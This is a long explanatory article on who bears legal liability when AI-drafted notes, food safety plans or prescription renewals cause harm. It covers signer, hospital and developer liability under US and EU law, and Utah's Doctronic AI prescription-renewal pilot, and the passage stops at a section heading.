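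The Eighth Circuit judges in *United States v. Austin DeCoster* did not say that an executive could go to prison simply for being in charge. In a separate opinion, Judge Gruender agreed with the dissent that prison for someone else's violation would raise serious constitutional concerns, but he voted to uphold the sentences because the trial judge had found the DeCosters themselves negligent. All three judges seemed to think prison would be unconstitutional if the liability were purely vicarious, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison Sentence for Responsible Corporate Actors Upheld*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2017, according to National Law Review's *Petition to Supreme Court Denied for DeCosters (Strict Criminal Liability)* (2017).

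Such cases are rare. Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years* lists only eighteen American food prosecutions since the 1980s and twelve people who went to prison. The blog is written by someone who sues food companies for a living and wants more prosecutions, but the list includes many cases in which executives received light punishment. Two brothers whose cantaloupes killed 33 people received probation. As far as the public record shows, nobody since the DeCosters has gone to prison as a responsible corporate officer without proof of intent.

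Marler Blog argues that prosecutors care less about how many people died than about whether they can prove that somebody lied. Intent to defraud or mislead turns the misdemeanour into a felony with up to three years in prison. A signature could do the most damage here, because a manager who signs that they reviewed the pH records without opening them has given prosecutors a false statement with a name and date on it.

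### The 2025 executive order

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations" (Federal Register, 2025). It declares strict liability offences "generally disfavored", tells agencies to consider civil penalties first, and says prosecutions should focus on people who knew their conduct was unlawful.

It's unclear whether the order covers the food and drug misdemeanour. The order applies to federal regulations that carry criminal penalties, but the misdemeanour is in a statute. Marler Blog wants the attorney general to confirm in writing that the order doesn't cover it. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) suggests that the order may be particularly important for companies the FDA regulates, because the misdemeanour is a strict liability offence. In its report under the order, the Department of Health and Human Services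 (2026) listed fourteen FDA offences, seven of them strict liability, and said it would evaluate alternatives to strict liability prosecution where appropriate.

Prosecutors still use the misdemeanour, at least against companies. Abuelito Cheese pleaded guilty to it in May 2026, a year after the order, over an outbreak that killed one person. But an executive who didn't know about a violation is probably less likely to face prosecution than before. In September 2025, the Justice Department also dissolved the branch that had handled these cases and moved its criminal food work to a new unit.

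Executives shouldn't rely too much on this, because the order gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court and a later president could revoke it. Most federal crimes have a five-year limitation period, so a new administration could prosecute some of what executives do now.

The order may also help licensed signers less. It tells agencies deciding whether to refer a case for prosecution to consider whether the person had specialised knowledge or a licence in a related industry. An expert who approved an AI draft with little scrutiny would find it harder to plead ignorance than an owner who knew nothing about food science, even if the owner had more power to prevent the harm. HHS announced its own referral policy in June 2025, according to Reed Smith's *HHS announces policy on criminal referrals for regulatory violations*.

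### The "moral crumple zone"

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Critics of medical AI similarly describe doctors as a "liability sink".

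There is some evidence that people do assign blame this way. Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim quotes, wrote in 2025 that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They noted that physicians were consistently seen as more liable than the AI vendor, the health system that adopted the tool or the regulators. The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients.

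Defenders of individual liability can reply that the law already considers how much control a person had. A court can't convict an executive who was powerless, or find a doctor negligent for missing what no competent doctor would have caught. Berz would also make the institutions that approve and endorse an AI system justify part of the decision to rely on it. A doctor signing a note usually has more choice than an operator with seconds to react, since the doctor can open the scan, call a colleague or leave the note unsigned.

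This reply works better for executives than for employees. Acme's president could hire more cleaners or close the warehouse. A radiologist whose hospital expects too many scans an hour can't lower that number, and has no defence as clear as the executive's defence of powerlessness. A court may consider what resources were available, but the patient's expert witness will probably talk about what a competent radiologist would have seen on the scan, not how many other scans were waiting.

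The London summariser is somewhere in between. They noticed the error, so they had a real chance to stop it, and saving the wrong file was their own mistake. But a practice could set up its system to stop anyone from filing the uncorrected version of a summary they have begun to correct.

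## When do the hospital, the company or the AI developer answer instead?

The London summariser couldn't change the software that let them file an uncorrected summary, but the practice and Anima Health could. The case for institutional liability is that organisations make many of the decisions that determine how often an error gets past the signer, so they should pay when one does.

### Why sue the organisation?

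A hospital chooses its AI scribe and can test it before using it on patients. It also decides how many appointments a doctor has in a day, and so how long the doctor can spend reading each draft.

A hospital can see patterns that no single signer sees. Suppose an AI scribe puts a made-up diagnosis in one of every 500 notes. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day will see one about every five weeks, and may not consider it important. A hospital that files 100,000 notes a year will have about 200, enough to show a pattern if someone collects the reports. The developer may see the same fault at many hospitals, and only the developer can retrain the model.

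Organisations can also pay, as already largely happens in the NHS in England. State-backed schemes pay negligence claims against hospital trusts and, since 2019, general practices, so compensation for a patient harmed by a practice's mistake doesn't depend on what the person who saved the file can afford. Similarly, if the pepper company sells a jar containing botulinum toxin, the poisoned customer can usually claim against the company under strict product liability, without having to find out who signed the food safety plan or whether a chatbot wrote it.

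There are two good objections to this. A large organisation may treat payouts as a running cost and leave the workload as it is. And if the organisation always pays, signers may feel they have less to lose by skimming, although they can still face discipline. These are reasons to hold the signer partly responsible, but not to excuse the organisation when its own choices caused the harm.

### An employer's liability for its staff

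When a doctor carelessly signs a false note, the patient's simplest route to compensation is usually vicarious liability, which makes the hospital pay for its employee's mistake. The doctor is also legally liable.

This route requires a person to have been negligent. An AI scribe isn't an employee, so if a careful doctor misses a drug name that is two letters off, the hospital has no employee's negligence to answer for. In the US, many doctors who work in hospitals are independent contractors or employees of a separate medical group. A hospital may still have to pay for their mistakes, but the patient must also prove that it led patients to believe these doctors were its own staff.

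Holding anyone liable could become harder as the tools improve. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) calls it a "legal fiction" that AI systems only ever advise and that the clinician is therefore always at fault for missing an error. Clinicians probably can't catch most of a system's mistakes in daily practice, particularly if their employer has told them the system outperforms them. A patient harmed by such a mistake would struggle to prove negligence against anyone. The article proposes compensating patients without asking who was at fault, as New Zealand already does for injuries caused by medical treatment. Patients would then be paid, but there would need to be some other way to put pressure on careless hospitals and developers.

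### The organisation's own negligence

Courts in many US states also recognise "corporate negligence" by the hospital itself, which owes its patients safe equipment, competent staff and adequate policies. These duties extend fairly naturally to buying an AI scribe. A patient could argue that the hospital never tested the scribe on its own consultations, or that it ignored staff who reported that the scribe had invented diagnoses. The doctor's signature is little defence for the hospital here, because the complaint is about what happened before the draft reached the doctor.

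Regulations can help define what a careful hospital would do. For example, a federal anti-discrimination rule finalised in 2024 requires health care providers to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The American Medical Association (AMA), which opposed that part of the rule, points out that it also applies to physicians. Individual doctors can therefore have a duty that a hospital is much better placed to carry out.

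Proving this kind of case is expensive. The patient needs the hospital's test results, complaint logs and staffing records, which the hospital has no reason to volunteer. Few patients could pay a lawyer to read as many documents as Cigna handed over in the suit about its batch denials, so such claims are more likely when many people have suffered the same harm or one person's injury is very serious.

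There may be few cases to learn from for some time. According to *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, lecture slides from NSO, a malpractice insurance programme for nurses, few negligent injuries ever become claims, and there is little sign so far of claims about software. The slides also raise the question of whether a developer owes patients any duty when a human is in the loop.

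### Is the software a product?

To win a product liability claim against the developer, a patient has to show that a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings caused the injury. But American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product.

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed a mother to pursue design defect claims against the developer of an AI chatbot over her teenage son's death, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The judge also limited the claims to defects in the app, excluding the ideas or expression in the chatbot's messages. It's unclear how that distinction would apply to an AI medical scribe. The words "likely angina" in a note are text, but a tendency to invent diagnoses when the recording is poor looks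 much more like a design defect.

When a human signature is required, the developer can argue that it warned the doctor to check every note and that the injury happened because the doctor didn't. Courts don't usually accept the second argument if the doctor's lapse was foreseeable. A company that sells an AI scribe as a way to save doctors time would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee some of them reading the notes quickly.

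Human review can also affect whether the FDA regulates the software. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Because clinicians are expected to check the recommendations, the developer may not need an official review before sale. A patient whom the tool later harms may then have less safety testing to cite against the developer, who may also be able to blame the doctor.

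### The Alabama heart-screening case

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know if anyone had inherited it. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise looked at the report before it went back to the clinic.

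The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that HeartWise didn't receive the ultrasound images and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed about two weeks later and died the same day of an inherited heart condition. His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors.

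*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Justia) is more complicated. The licence did say that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court relied on the licence's division of duties when it rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. The clinic's doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, diagnosing heart disease and deciding whether to refer a patient to a specialist.

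But the court gave other reasons too. It accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's rules. The widow's complaint didn't allege an error in either, and she had no evidence of one. She also didn't allege that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently. Her own heart specialist blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a screening programme meant for people in their fifties, and said he was not criticising HeartWise.

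This limits how far the case protects AI developers. HeartWise's software sorted measurements into normal and abnormal, and nobody showed that it had sorted them wrongly. An AI scribe that adds angina to a healthy man's record introduces an error before any doctor exercises judgement. The developer could still point to its licence, but a patient could reply that the licence made the doctor responsible for decisions about care, not for how the software worked.

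The court also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise because the family had looked at its website before booking, and a jury could conclude that what they read there helped persuade Sampson to go. The complaint alleged that HeartWise promised to take "the guesswork" out of a patient's health. A developer that tells doctors its tool only assists them may avoid liability on one claim but still face a fraud claim if it tells patients the tool will find their illness.

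The Supreme Court also sent the negligence claims against the doctors and the clinic back to the lower court, because the judge there had dismissed them even though the doctors had never asked for that. So the Supreme Court didn't decide whether the doctors had been careless.

### The learned intermediary

Drug companies have long had a similar defence. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor about a drug's risks has generally met its duty to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can judge whether the risk is worth taking. The rule has support in every US state, and the highest court or a statute has adopted it in 37 of them, according to Reed Smith's *The learned intermediary rule*. Reed Smith defends manufacturers, but few would dispute that the rule is well established.

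Whether the learned intermediary doctrine protects AI developers may depend on who receives the advice. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) compare software that advises a doctor with a chatbot that advises a patient. If software in the hospital's records system suggests a dose and a doctor decides whether to prescribe it, the doctrine may protect the developer from a claim that it failed to warn the patient. If a patient asks a chatbot, there is no doctor in between, so the reason for the protection disappears and the developer may have a duty to warn the patient directly.

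A required signature puts software in the first situation, which helps the developer. But the doctrine covers only warnings. It does not protect the developer from a patient's claim that the software was badly designed, or that the developer hid a known fault from the doctor as well as the patient.

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) also argues that the doctrine shouldn't apply to generative AI, even when a doctor does sign. It traces the doctrine to two assumptions, that the doctor could understand the product's risks and apply them to the patient, and that the manufacturer had no practical way to warn patients itself. When a language model invents convincing evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect the failure, and it can put a warning on the screen where the doctor works.

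This argument is more persuasive for advice than for notes. If a model cites a drug trial that doesn't exist, a doctor in a ten-minute appointment is unlikely to look it up. If it wrongly records that the patient complained of chest pain, the doctor, unlike the developer, was in the room and can recognize the error. A court could sensibly treat the doctor as a learned intermediary for the false note but not for the invented trial.

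Making developers liable to patients wouldn't necessarily reduce doctors' liability. Etkin and Joralemon argue that as patients' use of chatbots becomes foreseeable, a doctor who doesn't ask about it may fall below the standard of care. A patient might have stopped taking a prescribed drug on a chatbot's advice, and the usual questions about current medicines may not reveal this. In a survey of nearly 1,700 American physicians, 29 percent said no patient had ever told them about using AI. Asking about it at check-in would take little time, but doctors could then be sued for forgetting to ask.

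### Europe's duties on makers and users

The EU's AI Act focuses more on whether people can supervise an AI system properly than on who signs. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop "high-risk" systems, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems, such as hospitals, to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The requirement for authority matters because American rules on sign-off mostly give employees no right to refuse.

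Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they think it places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. The causes of automation bias include how the organisation using the system runs its work, as well as how the provider designed the screen. For example, a scribe company could display a clear warning about overreliance, and a hospital could still give doctors only 20 seconds to read each note. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a regulator would often need to know what the right decision was to prove that bias distorted the one made.

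Amendments agreed in 2026 delayed these duties until December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many tools that draft documents probably won't count as high-risk, including chatbots that write food safety plans and perhaps scribes that only take notes. A breach can lead to a fine, but the fine doesn't go to the injured patient.

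Compensation comes under a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Faegre Drinker's *Significant drug device developments of 2025* (2025) explains that the directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant can sue the maker of a faulty component as well as the maker of the finished product, and can choose from more defendants if the manufacturer is outside the EU. That could matter for an AI scribe built on another company's language model, or sold in Europe by an American company.

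The directive also deals with the human signature more directly than American law does. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defective scribe invents a diagnosis and a doctor carelessly signs it, the patient can still claim the full amount from the developer. The developer may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law, but it can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

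Patients still have to prove a defect, but a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that a defect is likely. However, the directive doesn't treat information in itself as a product, so a developer may argue that a false sentence in a note is only information. That would raise much the same question as the Florida case.

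Much will depend on national courts and on how each country writes the rules into law. *Beyond Automation* (2026) adds that a court has to assess a product defect, an organisation's failure and a professional's fault as separate legal grounds. The directive therefore doesn't excuse a doctor who signed without reading. A patient in Germany might have a good claim against the doctor, the hospital and the developer over the same note. The UK has left the EU and doesn't have to adopt the directive, so a patient in London would still have to argue about whether software is a product.

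In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI. The new rules therefore help claimants more against the maker of a faulty tool than against a hospital that used a decent one badly.

### Who wants whom to pay?

American doctors have become less willing to accept sole responsibility for AI tools as hospitals have started to require them. In 2025, a speaker on an AMA panel still said that physicians who use AI are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" (Medical Economics, *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*). The AMA's October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't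 have to stand between AI and patient harm when they don't control much of how the AI is built and used (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when a patient is harmed even though they used an AI product as intended. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require a particular tool should be responsible for the harmful errors that result.

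The last of these proposals is the easiest to defend, because a doctor who has to use the hospital's scribe didn't choose its risks. The shield for using a product "as intended" could go too far. The intended use of almost every scribe includes a doctor checking the note, so a doctor who skipped the check arguably hasn't used it as intended and shouldn't be protected, but a loosely worded law might protect that doctor anyway. The AMA represents the doctors who would benefit, although that doesn't make its argument about control wrong.

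Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do more to monitor how their systems perform, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in a system they can't see inside. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid extra monitoring after sale that ignores a product's actual risk. It's hard to satisfy both. If the developer doesn't monitor the tool and the hospital can't, the doctor reading the draft may be the only check left.

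Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, says the largest AI companies are in a "standoff" with health systems over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), he says that the health system is liable for now, but that developers may start to share liability as their systems act more independently. One company has already bought malpractice insurance for its AI. It did so voluntarily, and a developer has less reason to do the same if a doctor always signs off on its tool's output.

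### Two bills in Congress

The RISE Act, a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model, including its known failures, and keep it up to date. A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud.

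The bill would give professionals the better information they need about their tools, but it would also make the developer immune because a professional checks the output. A doctor who knows that a scribe invents one diagnosis in 500 still can't tell which note contains it. A careful doctor could miss it, and since the developer would be immune, the patient might have no one left to sue but the hospital.

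The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability. A hospital or other deployer could also be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

Neither bill seems to have become law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them. Lummis and Durbin are leaving the Senate then, so another member would have to reintroduce the RISE Act, while Hawley could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act. Until Congress acts, state law and private contracts will largely determine who pays.

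### Contracts and insurance

A contract can shift the cost of a claim from the party a court holds liable to another party. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. A developer might promise to reimburse a hospital if an error by the developer's AI scribe injures a patient, or the hospital might promise to reimburse the developer. A separate clause often caps what the developer owes, for instance at the fees the hospital paid over the past year, which could be far less than the cost of one serious injury.

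An indemnity clause in the hospital's contract with an AI developer generally doesn't stop a patient from suing the developer, because the patient didn't sign the contract. The clause instead requires the hospital to reimburse the developer's costs afterwards. The AMA's framework targets these clauses because they can undo the division of responsibility set by a court or legislature.

Large hospitals can negotiate their contracts with AI vendors, but a doctor with a small practice probably has to accept the vendor's terms. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* advises parties to state expressly who covers claims about algorithmic bias, and warns that vendors may resist broad indemnity, especially where they use a client's data to improve models for others. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece, warns AI companies that careful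 clinicians will eventually read terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on their licences. It says that disclaiming all liability was fine for appointment software but not for software that "writes a suicide risk assessment". It also urges investors to ask founders how they divide liability with clinicians, which might change contracts faster than a complaint from one doctor.

Insurance also matters, because a defendant who loses in court may have neither money nor cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude injuries arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for some kinds of professional and management cover.

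A doctor's malpractice policy may well cover a careless signature on an AI-written note, because the claim is about the doctor's professional conduct. The pepper company could be worse off if its general liability policy has an AI exclusion. If a customer is poisoned because workers followed a chatbot's plan and tested the brine too early, the insurer could argue that the injury arose from generative AI. The company might reply that the cause was untested peppers. If it lost the coverage dispute, it would be strictly liable to the customer without insurance coverage, and a small company could go bankrupt before paying the customer anything.

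### One false diagnosis and three ways to pay

Suppose an AI scribe adds angina to a healthy woman's record. Her doctor signs the note without reading it, a colleague reasonably relies on it to prescribe a heart drug, and she collapses. Her losses come to $1 million. The hospital had ignored earlier complaints about invented diagnoses, and the developer knew the scribe produced them from poor audio. A court judges the doctor 20 percent responsible, the hospital 50 percent and the developer 30 percent.

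Under individual liability in this example, only the signer pays, and only if they were careless. Under institutional liability, the hospital pays for harm caused by its AI tools even if nobody was careless, which goes further than current American law. Under shared liability, each party pays according to its part in causing the harm.

| | Individual liability | Institutional liability | Shared liability |
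|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor pays | $1,000,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Hospital pays | $0 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer pays | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Hospital pays if it agreed to indemnify the developer | $0 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Patient receives if the doctor had read the note carefully and still missed the error | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Patient receives if the developer has no money or insurance | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |

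A malpractice insurer would normally pay on the doctor's behalf, and the hospital may be paying the premiums. Under institutional liability, the hospital could try to recover money from the developer, but if a contract capped the developer's liability at $100,000, the hospital would still have to pay at least $900,000. If the doctor had been careful, shared liability would divide the doctor's part between the other two, so the hospital would pay $625,000 and the developer $375,000.

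The $700,000 figure applies where each defendant owes only its own share, as in some American states. In others, the patient could collect the developer's unpaid $300,000 from the hospital, which would then have to seek repayment from a developer with no money.

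## What happens when no human signs at all?

The patient with the false angina diagnosis could sue her doctor for carelessly signing the note. Utah has waived some of its rules so that a company called Doctronic can test an AI system that decides whether to renew prescriptions, eventually without a doctor reviewing the decision first. Every prescription still carries a doctor's name, but that name may come to mean very little.

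### How the AI renews a prescription

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes metformin for diabetes and has no refills left. She opens an account with Doctronic, proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle. The software compares the label with her records in Surescripts, a network that tracks prescriptions. She then answers questions about whether the drug is working and about any side effects, new illnesses or recent laboratory tests. If the software finds no problem with her answers and no dangerous combinations with her other medicines, it authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. When the pilot began, the company charged $4 per renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

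The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a case to a doctor if the case is unusually complex, falls outside clinical guidelines or involves conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist must be able to see that the renewal came from an AI.

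### The rules Utah waived

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time if the regulator in that field agrees. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) is the text that the office signed with Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing in October 2025. The division agreed that for 12 months it would not take action against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. It also relaxed several telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient, although Doctronic must log every decision the AI makes.

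Under another waiver, the division won't discipline a doctor who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. A doctor who reviews individual renewals does more than that, and could presumably still face discipline. The waiver would matter most once the AI starts renewing prescriptions without a prior check.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the doctor's role differently in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, which promises "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". These statements are hard to reconcile with the waiver, which the office doesn't list among the contract changes. The document also says a doctor may approve a renewal "through the protocol" set for the AI, without seeing the case. The doctor named on that renewal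 would then have neither written nor reviewed it, and the licensing division would have agreed not to hold the doctor responsible, though the patient could still sue.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

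### Does a doctor still approve each renewal?

Published accounts of the pilot disagree, partly because the contract has changed. The original contract had three phases. Doctors would check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would check every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. They would then check a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. Under the revised terms, a group of drugs can move to the second phase only after it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

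The state's explicit statements all put the pilot in the first phase. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that every request still needed a licensed practitioner's authorisation, and it repeated this in May 2026. Its FAQ, which is recent enough to cover pilots approved in October, doesn't report that any drug group has moved past the first phase. So on the public record, a doctor still approves each renewal. The contract was due to end in October 2026 unless the office extended it, and the FAQ doesn't give the office's decision.

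### The first five months of data

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9 percent, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97 percent of recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of these, and in about 22, neither doctor would find renewal appropriate.

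Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The analyses Doctronic supplied rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst, and no one had reported a serious safety incident to the office by the three-month update. The doctors work with Doctronic and the sample was small, but the state has begun an independent evaluation.

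That comparison is sensible, but it has a serious gap because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a blood test last week showed that the woman on metformin has failing kidneys, which can make the drug dangerous, and nobody has told her yet. She would truthfully report no problems, and the AI and both doctors might all approve the renewal, which would count as perfect agreement.

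The AI sent the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in about three in ten of them. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could save patients needless delays, but reviewers would need to measure agreement again, because the current figures are for the AI before tuning.

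### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

John Whyte, who runs the AMA, objected as soon as Utah announced the pilot. He told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability" and that decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact.

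The state refused the call for immediate suspension a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every refill decision. This was a good argument against suspending the pilot immediately, but it relied on the review that the pilot is meant to phase out. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

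Critics also worried that the AI doesn't see a patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied in a memorandum on May 6 that many ordinary renewals are also made without the full record. For example, covering doctors approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation. Requiring full records would also exclude some patients without a regular doctor, who may benefit most. The office therefore proposed that Doctronic recommend that patients share their records or have a free video visit, and ask for a reason if they decline.

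The office accepted that this comparison is weakened because a pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine them, and records matter most for long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic handles. Its claim that the drug list leaves out drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring is less convincing, because metformin is on the list and, according to the memorandum itself, kidney tests are relevant to metformin.

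The office proposed stricter rules for some riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI should ask about signs of bleeding and send the patient to a doctor if there are any. The patient should also see a doctor after about 90 days and have current test results on file. The state has removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, was still not satisfied in June. It argued that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone don't prove the AI is safe to work independently. Before doctors check less, it wants clear lines of responsibility and independent evidence, including on whether the AI misses important problems.

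### Who pays if a renewal harms someone?

The contract leaves patients' legal remedies against Doctronic intact and requires the company to cover any claims against the state agencies that arise from the pilot. But according to the May memorandum, Doctronic's own terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also stated that the service created no doctor–patient relationship, and they capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient left with kidney failure might have had to persuade a court to disregard these terms before it would consider the claim itself.

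The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. A patient's lawyer could quote that reasoning, although it wouldn't bind a judge. The state's FAQ now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

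They must also have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or insure themselves. The original Doctronic contract required adequate "financial resources" but didn't mention insurance. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Its protection for patients depends on the policy's limits and exclusions, which the state's FAQ doesn't describe. A start-up that insures itself promises to pay claims from its own money, and that promise is worth little if the start-up fails.

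A patient could sue the doctor named on the prescription, accuse Doctronic of negligence or try a product liability claim, but it also isn't clear what the patient would have to prove. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford who is on the state's advisory group, told Marketplace that courts haven't decided whether the company behind the AI is responsible in the way a signing doctor is, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Mello thinks most of the drugs are low risk but worries that approval for one use of AI quickly leads to many more.

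### Legion Health and the newer pilots

Utah's second agreement is with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI can't handle antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. The agreement keeps patients' legal remedies, as Doctronic's does, but sets firmer tests.

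In October 2026 Utah approved three more AI pilots that could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One of them, Nolla Health, is the first that can issue initial prescriptions, for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
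|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose milder acne and prescribe creams or gels |
| Check before the pharmacy gets the prescription | A doctor, for the first 250 in each drug group | A doctor, for the first 250 requests | Two doctors, for every prescription in the first stage |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure in the original contract | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stops |
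| Next stage | Doctors check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards | Doctors check the next 1,000 requests afterwards, with over 99% agreement | Doctors check every week, afterwards |
| Long-term check | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Doctronic's early results would have failed Legion's first test, even on the more favorable 97 percent figure. The two companies may not measure agreement the same way, but it's odd that the pilot with the longer drug list began without a published pass mark.

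### An eye test without a doctor's reading

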